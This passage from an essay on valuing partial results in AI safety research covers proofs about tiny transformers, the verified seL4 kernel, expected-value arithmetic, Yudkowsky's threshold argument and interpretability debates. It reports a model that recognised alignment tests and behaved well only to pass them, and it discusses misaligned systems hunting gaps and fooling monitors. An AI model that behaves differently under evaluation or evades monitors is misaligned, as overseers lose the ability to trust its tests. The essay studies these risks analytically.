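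Dickson is right that a proof doesn't protect against a false assumption. The compiler case also supports Ammann, because the proof confined the errors to a few known places, which engineers could repair. But a compiler works on formal languages with exact rules, and cells and people don't come with such rules. Estimators should therefore assign a much higher probability to a sound guarantee for a verified software system than to the same guarantee for a system that gives biological advice.

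### Proofs about very small networks

Researchers can avoid most of the world-model problem by choosing a task they can define completely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, one attention head, a hidden dimension of 32 and about 8,300 parameters. The networks were trained from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

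The researchers aimed to prove a minimum accuracy for each network with as little computation as possible. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the sequence means 64 times as many inputs. The researchers could feasibly do this only for sequences of up to four numbers.

The researchers reverse-engineered one of the networks to find shorter proofs. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, so the largest number dominates. The network then copies the number it attends to, and the order of the numbers barely matters.

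These facts let a proof skip most inputs. One proof handles the network's internal pathways separately and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
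| The same, without one of the bounding techniques | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 95.3% guarantee takes about four million times less computation than the exact check. The shorter proofs lower the bound far more, for a much smaller further saving in computation. The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the explanation of how they work is incomplete, and the proofs have to allow for what it leaves out.

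Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "structureless" error. Parts of a network look like noise to researchers, and because a proof must hold in every case, it has to allow for all this noise combining in the worst possible way.

Suppose a network has 10,000 unexplained terms, each pushing the output up or down by 1. If the terms are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 100. A proof has to cover the worst case, where they all push the same way and the total is 10,000. With a million terms, the typical total is about 1,000 and the worst case is a million, so the gap widens as networks grow.

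Some of the proofs were useless even on the small networks. One method of bounding the leftover terms guaranteed an accuracy of only about 3 in a million, while random guessing would be right 1 time in 64.

The Alignment Research Center's sampling-free method presumes that the terms are independent, so it avoids this worst case. In the invented example, it would estimate a total near 100 instead of allowing for 10,000. However, the result is an estimate, not an upper bound. It can be wrong without warning if training has created a connection that nobody has found, and the dangerous behaviour may lie in such a connection.

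The centre has tested its method on larger networks than these transformers, but those had random weights, whereas the transformers had learned a task. A sensible next tier would combine the two achievements in an efficient and accurate prediction for a trained network of several layers. That would still be far from a leading language model, and someone would still have to define dangerous behaviour precisely enough to estimate how often it occurs.

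A success at one size doesn't show how quickly the required computation and the error will grow with size. Gross and colleagues tested their approach on 604 further networks with sequences of various lengths. Results like these give forecasters a trend, so a tier for a restricted-setting result should require success at several stated sizes.

Compact proofs may also have a less ambitious use. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods, since a better explanation of a network allows a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Interpretability researchers could use this test on small models even if nobody ever certified a large one.

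### A verified kernel and an attacked helicopter

The clearest example of a component-level success comes from operating systems. A microkernel is the part of an operating system that must run with full privileges. It keeps programs separate and controls how they communicate, so an attacker who compromises it can take over the rest of the system.

The designers of the seL4 microkernel proved that its C code behaves exactly as a formal specification requires. This rules out several common kinds of bug, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. According to *seL4*, the team's account of the original proof, they assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct.

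The team later removed one of these assumptions, that the compiler is correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, and another that the kernel enforces its access rules. The team strengthened this partial guarantee one assumption at a time, and the kernel was usable throughout.

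The work was expensive. Fisher and colleagues give these figures for the kernel:

- about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof
- 2 person-years to design and build it
- 11 person-years to prove it correct
- another 9 person-years to improve the proof tools

Proving the kernel correct took more than five times as much work as building it. The verified kernel was only slightly slower than an unverified competitor, taking 227 processor cycles for a standard operation compared with the competitor's 206.

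DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tried to make drones and other vehicles resistant to remote attack. The programme first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed the legitimate operator's computer.

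Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of memory errors and that it ignored malformed messages and messages from senders without the right credentials. After 16 months, the red team received the new version with all its source code and design documents. The team had another six weeks to disrupt it over a wireless link but failed to do so.

The next test was harder for the defenders. The quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter now each carried a computer running seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other held ordinary Linux software, including a program that processed camera images. The programme gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux partition, as though the team had already broken in.

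Six weeks later, the red team still had not escaped from that partition or disrupted either vehicle. During one flight, it attacked from inside the quadcopter and destroyed the camera program, but every function needed for flying kept working.

These failures are good evidence about the attacks the red team was allowed to try. The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. The proofs for the quadcopter don't cover radio jamming, which can stop messages from arriving. Six weeks is also short compared with the years that a vehicle or an AI data centre spends in service.

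For guaranteed safe AI, the verified kernel seL4 is a working component of a much larger design. It could keep an AI program inside its partition, but it wouldn't show whether a chemical recipe or grid plan that the program sends out through a permitted channel is safe to use. Showing that would take a world model and a safety specification.

### Components that add and components that depend on each other

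The value of a component depends on whether it is useful alone. Suppose a planned system needs a verified software base, A, and a trustworthy world model, B. A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 20% chance, independently of each other, and the complete system is worth 100. The table compares three assumptions about what each part would be worth without the other.

| Outcome | Probability | Value if the parts add | Value if each needs the other | Value if only A works alone |
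|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B only | 0.10 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value | | 29 | 10 | 22 |

A binary model gives 10 in every case because it counts only the complete system. This result is correct when each part is useless without the other, but it misses almost two-thirds of the value when the parts' values add up.

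Guaranteed safe AI probably resembles the last column. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "quick partial successes" even if their most ambitious proposals fail. Their examples include verified sensors, remote kill switches and hardware that works only in a permitted area. DARPA's helicopter had a verified component of this kind, which kept the aircraft inside a set zone even when a camera module had malicious software preinstalled. A formal definition of harm would be much less useful alone, because without a world model nobody could check which actions cause harm.

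When parts depend on each other, success in one raises the value of work on the other. Raising B's chance from 20% to 30% is worth 5 while A is uncertain and 10 once A works. If the values of the parts simply add, the same increase is worth 7 whether or not A works.

Dependence also affects which part should come first. Suppose each part costs 4 and is useless without the other. A funder who starts with A will go on to B half the time, at an expected cost of 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Starting with B has an expected cost of 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, because the funder usually learns that the plan has failed before paying for A. The expected benefit is 10 either way. Teams often prefer to start with the part they know how to build, and can then report successful components for years without knowing whether the harder part will work.

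Components can also overlap. If two independent safeguards each miss 1 attack in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000. Whichever is deployed first stops 99% of attacks, and the other adds less than one percentage point. Adding their separate values would therefore count nearly all of the benefit twice. Independence is doubtful when an intelligent attacker can look for one trick that defeats both.

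### What AI-written proofs change

The effort needed to verify components like seL4 may be falling quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of machine-checkable proof for prize-winning results on how densely spheres can be packed in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a detailed human-prepared plan for 8 dimensions and from the original paper for 24.

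The seL4 team wrote about 44,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 200,000 lines would have taken about four and a half person-years. The comparison is rough because one project dealt with software and the other with mathematics, they used different proof languages, and line counts don't measure difficulty. For software, *ProofStudio* (2026) cites an October 2026 post in which Anthropic claims that language models are making formal verification feasible "at a much larger scale". Anthropic sells such models, so the claim needs independent support.

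Even if AI made proofs easier, people would still have to decide what to prove. If AI did nine-tenths of the proving for a microkernel like seL4, building and proving it would take about 3 person-years instead of 13, and 2 of those would be design and construction. Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took more effort than CompCert partly because it is hard to define correct behaviour for a microkernel. A compiler such as CompCert only has to preserve the meaning of a program. A requirement like "don't cause harm" is harder to define than correct behaviour for a microkernel or a compiler.

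Translation into formal language is another source of error. Hansen warns, in a 2026 preprint that *ProofStudio* also cites, that checking an AI's formal translation doesn't guarantee that the original proof in ordinary language is correct. A safety proof has the same weakness if the AI that writes it also writes the formal statement of what it proves.

Hatfield-Dodds, who is sceptical of guarantees about the physical world, broadly supports using AI to build verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work. If ordinary companies start building verified software with AI for commercial reasons, verified components will become more likely, but much of that progress will happen without a safety grant and so belongs in tier 0.

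In the two-part example, suppose AI makes the verified software base certain to succeed but leaves the world model's chance at 20%. If each part needs the other, the expected value rises from 10 to 20, and further improvements in software proofs can't raise it. If the software base is also useful alone, the expected value rises from 22 to 44, and 24 of the 44 comes from futures where nobody builds the world model.

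## How much a partial result is worth

In the two-part example, a verified software base without a world model was worth either 0 or 30, depending on whether anyone could use the software base by itself. A value curve, the function that assigns a value to each possible technical result, makes that kind of assumption explicit. Two people can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about an agenda because they have different curves in mind.

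### Four value curves

Let x be the share of the technical goal that researchers reach, from 0 to 1, and let full success be worth 100. The table applies four curves to one hypothetical research agenda. The diminishing-returns column uses 100 × √x, and the S-curve column uses 100 × x³ ÷ (x³ + (1 − x)³).

| Share of the goal reached | Probability | Step | Straight line | Diminishing returns | S-shape |
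|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 | 50 | 71 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 | 75 | 87 | 96 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value | | 2 | 17.5 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

The step curve is the binary model, which counts only full success. With diminishing returns, the same agenda is worth almost 13 times as much as under the step curve. For the step curve to give the same value as the straight line, the chance of full success would have to rise from 2% to 17.5%, so the choice of curve can matter far more than whether that chance is 2% or 3%.

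Each shape suits some kinds of work. A proof that lacks an essential lemma proves nothing, so its curve is a step. If a tool protects power stations one at a time, ten protected stations are worth about ten times as much as one, so the curve is a straight line. Returns diminish when researchers fix the most common failures first. An S-shape fits a system whose parts do little until most are in place, after which further refinements add little.

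The shape of the curve also depends on how the estimator measures x. Russell's standard is a millionfold reduction in risk. A thousandfold reduction is halfway there if the estimator counts factors of ten, but only 0.1% of the way if the estimator divides 1,000 by 1,000,000. Either way, it removes 99.9% of the original risk. The estimator therefore has to state the unit of x, or else skip the curve and give each tier a value directly.

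### The threshold argument

The main argument for a step comes from computer security. Yudkowsky set it out in two dialogues published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation where he works on AI risk. Applied to alignment, it has four premises:

- A capable misaligned system searches for ways around its constraints, so its failures are not random accidents.
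- One gap is enough for it to succeed.
- A partial result leaves gaps.
- The system will find at least one of them.

If all four are true, a partial result barely changes the chance of catastrophe.

The earlier MIRI dialogue supports the premise about searching. Strong optimisation can reach system states that the designers failed to imagine, even if nobody intends harm. Ordinary testing finds the failures that happen often by chance, which may not be the ones that strong optimisation would select.

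The characters in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* discuss a start-up that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods, and whose founder plans to think about security later. The security expert replies that every component exposed to an attacker is a liability, and so is everything that component interacts with. The start-up can't add robustness at the end, because it has to build all of those parts robustly.

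Much depends on a misaligned system's ability to find gaps. Suppose a design has 20 gaps, and the system independently has the same chance of finding and exploiting each one.

| Gaps closed | Chance of staying safe if each open gap has a 50% chance of exploitation | The same, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 15 | 3% | 95% |
| 19 | 50% | 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

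Against the stronger system, closing half the gaps barely reduces the risk, while closing the last one reduces it by 50 percentage points. Against the weaker system, closing half the gaps removes about half the risk. The threshold argument therefore applies much better to superintelligence than to systems that miss most of the gaps in their safeguards.

The dialogue also contains a point in favour of results that hold only in restricted settings. The expert says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code with the same care. They accept fewer features in return for better security. A safety method that works only for narrow AI systems could similarly be worth a lot, provided that people were willing to use narrow systems.

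### The arithmetic of log-odds

One of the dialogue's characters says that raising the drone project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that effort usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

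Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point.

| Starting probability | After one more unit of log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.017 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 15% | 32% | 17 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

Plotted against log-odds, probability follows the logistic curve, which is an S-shape. It is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends.

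In MIRI's dialogue, the odds against the drone project start at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might multiply its chances by five and bring the odds to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to 0.0%. The dialogue contrasts this with a project that has a 15% chance, where it could make sense to look for improvements. Multiplying that project's odds by five would raise its chance to 47%. This increase in probability is about 80,000 times the increase for the drone project, from the same proportional improvement in the odds.

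A small increase in a low probability can still matter because gains in log-odds add up across projects. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1%, and five projects each add one unit of log-odds. The chance rises to 2.7%, 7%, 17%, 36% and then 60%, so the first project adds 1.7 percentage points and the fifth adds 24. A funder who valued each project as if it were the only one would credit the five with less than 9 points in total, when together they add 59.

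In 2022, Yudkowsky accepted that enough contributions of this kind could add up to survival, though he didn't expect it. He proposed, partly to keep people motivated, that they measure their work by how much it raises humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubled a very small chance of survival would then count as one bit, however small the chance was.

Log-odds are useful for describing how research changes a probability, but they are a poor measure of value. Suppose one plan leaves a 0.5% chance of survival. A second plan has an even chance of leaving 0.1% or 1%, which averages 0.55%, so it is better. But its average log-odds correspond to only 0.32%, so anyone who maximised expected log-odds would pick the first plan. Anyone building an outcome ladder should convert log-odds back to probabilities before assigning values.

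### Replies to the threshold argument

Several imperfect safeguards may protect better together than any one of them would alone. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for combining them in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He doubts that either reading a model's internals or testing its behaviour will protect against superintelligence with high reliability, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would still use both, because their errors are partly unrelated and because more checks make deception riskier for the AI.

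The one-gap premise can even favour the defenders. Suppose a harmful plan needs five steps, and a monitor has an independent 30% chance of noticing each. The system has to avoid detection at every step, so it completes the plan only 17% of the time. But if the system has learned one trick that always fools the monitor, extra steps don't lower its chance of success. A plan that needs only one step is also much harder to stop.

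Detecting a harmful plan helps only if somebody acts on the warning. Yudkowsky has described a company that learns from interpretability research that its model might be planning to deceive it. Nobody knows how to fix the problem, rivals are close behind, and the managers carry on. If managers act on half of all warnings, the monitor in the example prevents about 42% of the harmful plans instead of 83%.

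Another reply is that researchers may not need a method that works on superintelligence. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) distinguishes methods that work at any level of intelligence from methods that work on systems capable enough to reduce the overall risk. Such systems might do alignment research, strengthen cyberdefence, or expose misaligned behaviour in other AIs. Martin cites Leike and colleagues, who know of no method that scales indefinitely but think one that can align an automated alignment researcher would be enough.

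This reply moves the step to an easier point on the scale but doesn't remove it. The result still has to be good enough for people to trust the research the assistant produces. A subtly misaligned assistant could hand over a flawed method, and its users would have to find the flaw in work they could not have done themselves.

A temporary method can also give researchers more time to find a full solution. Suppose a partial result keeps AI systems under control for two more years, and in each of those years researchers have a 10% chance of finding a full solution. The delay is worth 19% of the value of full success. If their chance is 1% a year, it is worth only about 2%.

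MIRI now looks to governments for that time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says the institute has put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment. The institute aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. That strategy follows naturally from a belief that partial technical results are worth very little, but such results could also help bring about a shutdown. Martin suggests that if alignment is extremely hard, good tests and interpretability tools could show this and give people a reason to stop.

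### Value from uncertainty about difficulty

Even someone who accepts that alignment has a threshold may not know where it is. Let D be the true difficulty of the problem, and suppose that a result is sufficient up to difficulty d. If it is worth V when it suffices and nothing otherwise, its expected value is

v(d) = V × P(D ≤ d)

Averaging over uncertainty about the difficulty turns a step at an unknown point into a smooth curve. A person who is certain of the difficulty gets a step. If every difficulty between two limits is equally likely, the curve is a straight line between them. If the problem is probably easy, the curve shows diminishing returns, and if the difficulty is most likely somewhere in the middle, the curve is S-shaped.

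Martin's ten levels provide a scale for D. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be sufficient if the problem turned out to be that hard, and later levels build on earlier ones. The table uses invented numbers for the probability each person assigns to the true difficulty being at that level or below.

| Level | What would be sufficient | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without reckless goals | 10% | 1% |
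| 2 | Careful training on human feedback | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | Adding feedback from AI systems that imitate human judges | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | Oversight that helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | Using aligned AIs to research better oversight | 70% | 15% |
| 6 | Adding advanced interpretability to oversight | 80% | 25% |
| 7 | Dangerous but contained experiments on misaligned systems | 88% | 35% |
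| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise | 94% | 60% |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning | 97% | 85% |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible | – | – |

The first five levels account for 70 percentage points for the optimist and 15 for the pessimist, while the next four account for 27 for the optimist and 70 for the pessimist. Extending what researchers can handle from level 4 to level 6 is worth 25% of V to the optimist and 15% to the pessimist. Extending it from level 6 to level 8 is worth 14% to the optimist and 35% to the pessimist, so both should value partial results but fund different ones.

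The same reasoning works with log-odds. Someone who is evenly divided between a world with a 1% chance of success and a world with a 50% chance should expect one more unit of log-odds to add about 12 percentage points, nearly all of it from the easier world. Yudkowsky can reply that he isn't evenly divided. The threshold argument therefore depends on confidence that the problem is hard, as well as on the claim that it has a threshold.

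Difficulty can also be measured in effort. Suppose the problem could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years, with equal probability for each factor of ten. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of having done enough, and each doubling adds about 7.5. The career estimate used a similar rule, except that each doubling removed a share of the remaining risk rather than adding a fixed number of points.

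Martin's scale only puts the levels in order, so converting them to numbers takes care. He suspects there are large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. He also expects more capable systems to need higher levels, so a result can lose value as AI improves, even if nobody finds a flaw in it. In 2023 he thought GPT-4 needed something between levels 2 and 3, but that the next model might need level 5.

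Progress that others would make anyway should not count. If other teams would reach level d₀ without the grant, the result is worth V × [P(D ≤ d) − P(D ≤ d₀)]. Martin takes a similar rule from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that a method is worth supporting if it goes beyond what the field would otherwise do and lowers the risk in some scenarios.

### The dispute over interpretability

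Researchers argued about the value of incomplete understanding in late 2025, when Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The podcast host Robert Wiblin had already described Nanda as believing that the most ambitious vision for interpretability was "probably dead".

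Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0% in the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

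The researchers had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on just two contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler features, did no better, although the field had spent years on them. Nanda and his colleagues concluded that the researchers had not needed deep understanding to do something useful.

This is good evidence against a curve that gives no value to partial understanding, because a crude method exposed a failure that the standard tests had missed. But subtracting the pattern only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. The change might also have affected the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests, and the DeepMind team calls side effects like these a core difficulty in this kind of work. A more capable model might not have such a simple pattern to remove.

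Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, each giving a small and perhaps misleading clue. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger. It could show whether a model is honest or scheming, even when both explanations predict the same outward behaviour. Gao also expects full understanding to work on future systems that differ from current ones, or at least to give a warning before a method fails. He writes that many pragmatic approaches will definitely break at some point.

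Gao values incomplete understanding largely as a step towards complete understanding. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in new models that the team trained to be sparse, not in existing ones. Gao hopes that a fully understood GPT-1, OpenAI's small 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2.

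The choice of metric can by itself make gradual progress look all-or-nothing. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests to detect any progress. Depending on how strict the test is, a funder might conclude that a decade of work has produced nothing or that the problem is nearly solved.

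One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because AI systems contain more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changed the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if the goal is only a more robust answer. Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods can achieve less at best, since developers who optimise against a warning sign train models to hide it. Deeper understanding might let developers find and correct the cause of the problem.

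The DeepMind team and Gao disagree about how the payoff grows with progress and how likely full success is. The DeepMind team sees value in partial progress and little prospect of full success, because the errors in its tools show no sign of disappearing. Gao sees a large payoff from full success and several promising routes to it. The DeepMind team does not want ambitious work to stop, but calls it "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by results on practical tasks.

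Stepping stones do worse on that test than tools do. An understandable GPT-1 would be little help to anyone auditing a leading model, so its direct value might be close to zero even if it made the next result much more likely. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related objection that interpretability tools take more resources than simple behavioural tests but have to outperform them, so the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. A ladder can include a stepping stone's value by adding the probability that it leads to a higher tier, but only for progress after the ladder's stated date, because earlier progress already counts in the higher tiers.

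*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is partly right, and that the pragmatic side is right that research needs real behaviour and data. The Sonnet 4.5 case gives funders reason to assign a clearly positive value to tools that expose hidden failures. Researchers have not yet completely understood a leading model, so the value at the top of the curve is still a matter of judgement.

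### When a partial result does harm

The 0% score for Sonnet 4.5 also shows how a partial result can have negative value. The model's greater capability had made the test less informative, but a developer who took the score at face value would have believed that the model had no alignment problem.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Every safe model passes a certain test, but so do 80% of dangerous ones. A pass should lower the developer's estimate only to about 8%. If the developer treats the model as safe and removes other protections, the test has made things worse.

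In the five-tier example, a guarantee in one domain was worth 100. Suppose that it has a 20% chance of creating false confidence, and that the net result in that case is a loss of 300. Its expected value falls to

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

That tier has a probability of 0.04, so the agenda's total falls by 0.04 × 80 = 3.2, from 15.25 to 12.05.

The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. At 22.5%, the guarantee is worth no more than the component below it on the ladder, and any higher figure would reorder the tiers. At 25%, the guarantee is worth nothing. Above about 33%, the agenda's total is less than the 10 that the binary model gives, so p × V is no longer a lower bound. The loss of 300 is an average, and a few far larger losses could account for most of it.

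An estimator can split the 20% into two parts to discuss separately. It might be a 25% chance that one of the guarantee's assumptions is false, multiplied by an 80% chance that somebody relies on the guarantee and causes harm. Stating the assumptions clearly would lower the second number, as would keeping other safeguards in place. If it fell to 40% and the benefits stayed the same, the guarantee would be worth 60.

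Harm can also come from a method that works for a while. Martin notes that training on human feedback makes a model more useful and easier to sell as well as better behaved. If the method is not sufficient for more powerful systems, it may speed up their development while hiding their misalignment. Let H be the harm that a method does when it turns out to be insufficient:

v(d) = V × P(D ≤ d) − H × P(D > d)

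If a method is sufficient up to level 6, with V at 100 and H at 50, the optimist in the table values it at 80 − 10 = 70 and the pessimist at 25 − 37.5 = −12.5. They could agree completely about what the method does and still disagree about whether anyone should develop it. Martin sums up the resulting attitude as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities". He thinks uncertainty about difficulty weakens the claim that such work is harmful overall, because nobody knows which methods will be sufficient.

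### Futures with more than two values

All these values are based on a single gap, W, between a good future and a bad one. Using one gap is reasonable if a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and if humanity would otherwise have time to correct its other mistakes. Differences between the futures in which humanity survives would then be small compared with the difference between survival and extinction.

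The philosopher William MacAskill disputes this in *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), arguing that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely. He thinks the quality of the future is the larger and more neglected problem, though probably harder to influence.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* bases part of its case on a model in which the value of the future is the product of many factors, each a fraction of the best possible. A civilisation that achieves 90% on each of ten factors gets only 35% of the best possible value. One that achieves 100% on nine factors and 10% on the last gets 10%.

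With many factors, most futures have a value near zero and a few have a value near the maximum. Outcomes are then almost binary again, but survival is no longer the threshold for success. A partly aligned AI that kept people alive and comfortable while pursuing a crude version of their goals would be close to a failure, though it would be close to a success on a view that rates a world much like the present one, without its suffering, as nearly the best possible.

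The average value of surviving futures affects which partial results look best. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and surviving futures achieve on average 10% of the best possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 percentage points of expected value, while raising the average from 10% to 11% adds 0.8. If surviving futures already average 95%, an extra point of survival adds 0.95, which is more than the 0.8 added by raising the average one point.

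In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the people who developed this way of measuring the future warned against taking a low fraction to mean an empty or miserable world. The present world with its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be very good to live in. People who care mainly about people alive today can reasonably reject a scale on which such a world scores close to zero.

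A critic of the essays objected that factors between zero and one leave out futures that are worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering animals through space. Including them could make the value of a partial success negative. Suppose a result prevents extinction but leaves a 10% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good. If the other 90% of futures achieve a tenth of the best possible value, the average is −1% of that value (0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 100%), slightly worse than extinction.

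## Continuous payoffs and heavy tails

An outcome ladder gives each tier a single value, although the results within a tier can differ enormously. "A component others adopt" could mean a tool that one company uses or one that every major developer uses. A continuous payoff distribution replaces the tiers with a probability for every range of values.

If a payoff X can't be negative, its expected value is the area under the exceedance curve, which plots the chance of getting more than each value x:

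EV = ∫ P(X > x) dx, from x = 0 upwards

This integral is the sum over steps as the step size shrinks to zero. It weights each small increment of value, dx, by the probability of reaching it.

A continuous payoff distribution gives a funder more information than a set of outcome tiers when the outcome is a quantity, such as the size of a reduction in risk. It is especially useful for the best outcomes, because the top tier often has no upper limit. It adds little when the outcomes differ in kind, such as a theorem about toy networks and a verified operating system.

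Many research programmes produce nothing usable, and no smooth curve represents that well. The estimator can combine the two approaches by giving "nothing" its own probability and using a curve for the other outcomes. If an agenda has a 60% chance of producing nothing and an average payoff of 7.39 otherwise, its expected value is 0.4 × 7.39, or about 2.96.

### Lognormal payoffs

A payoff is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

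X = m × e^(σZ)

Here m is the median, Z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and σ sets the spread. Lognormal payoffs arise when many independent factors multiply. The benefit of a safety technique might depend on how well it works, how many systems use it and how long it stays effective. A failure in any of these shrinks the product.

The spreads of independent factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A factor with σ = 1 has a 90% chance of lying between about a fifth of its median and five times its median. The product of four such factors has σ = √4 = 2, and the top of its 90% range is more than 700 times the bottom.

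A lognormal payoff with median m has a mean of m × e^(σ²/2). The mean exceeds the median because a large success can be much further above the median than a failure can be below it. With m = 1 and σ = 2, a result at the 95th percentile is about 26 above the median, while a worthless result is only 1 below it.

| σ | 90% of outcomes lie between | Mean, if the median is 1 | Chance of beating the mean | Share of the mean from the top 1% |
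|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 and 5.2 | 1.65 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.037 and 27 | 7.39 | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.007 and 139 | 90 | 7% | 75% |

The last column gives the share of the mean that comes from the top 1% of outcomes. Weighting each outcome by its size moves the bell curve for Z to the right by σ, and the 99th percentile of Z is 2.326, so this share is Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ(z) is the probability that Z is below z. For σ = 2, it is Φ(−0.326), or 37%.

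Mathematicians classify every lognormal distribution as heavy-tailed, but at σ = 0.1 the top 1% of outcomes account for only 1.3% of the mean. An estimator who calls a payoff heavy-tailed should therefore state σ or the share of the mean that comes from the top 1% of outcomes.

Small disagreements about the upper tail produce large disagreements about the mean. Suppose two forecasters both use a lognormal distribution with a median of 1, but one puts the 95th percentile at 27 and the other at 50. The first distribution has σ = 2 and a mean of 7.39, while the second has σ = 2.38 and a mean of about 17.

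### Pareto payoffs

The Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, has a heavier upper tail than any lognormal. It has a minimum value, k, and an exponent, α:

P(X > x) = (k ÷ x)^α, for x ≥ k

With α = 1, a payoff ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be exceeded, at every point on the scale. With α = 2, it is a hundredth as likely. The mean is αk ÷ (α − 1) if α is greater than 1.

| α | Median, if the minimum is 1 | Mean | Share of the mean from the top 1% |
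|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 | 2 | No finite mean | – |

At α = 1, outcomes between 1 and 10 contribute 2.3 to the mean, and so does each tenfold range above that, without limit, so the mean is infinite. If α is below 1, each range contributes more than the one before it. In both cases, the average of a simulated sample never settles as the sample grows.

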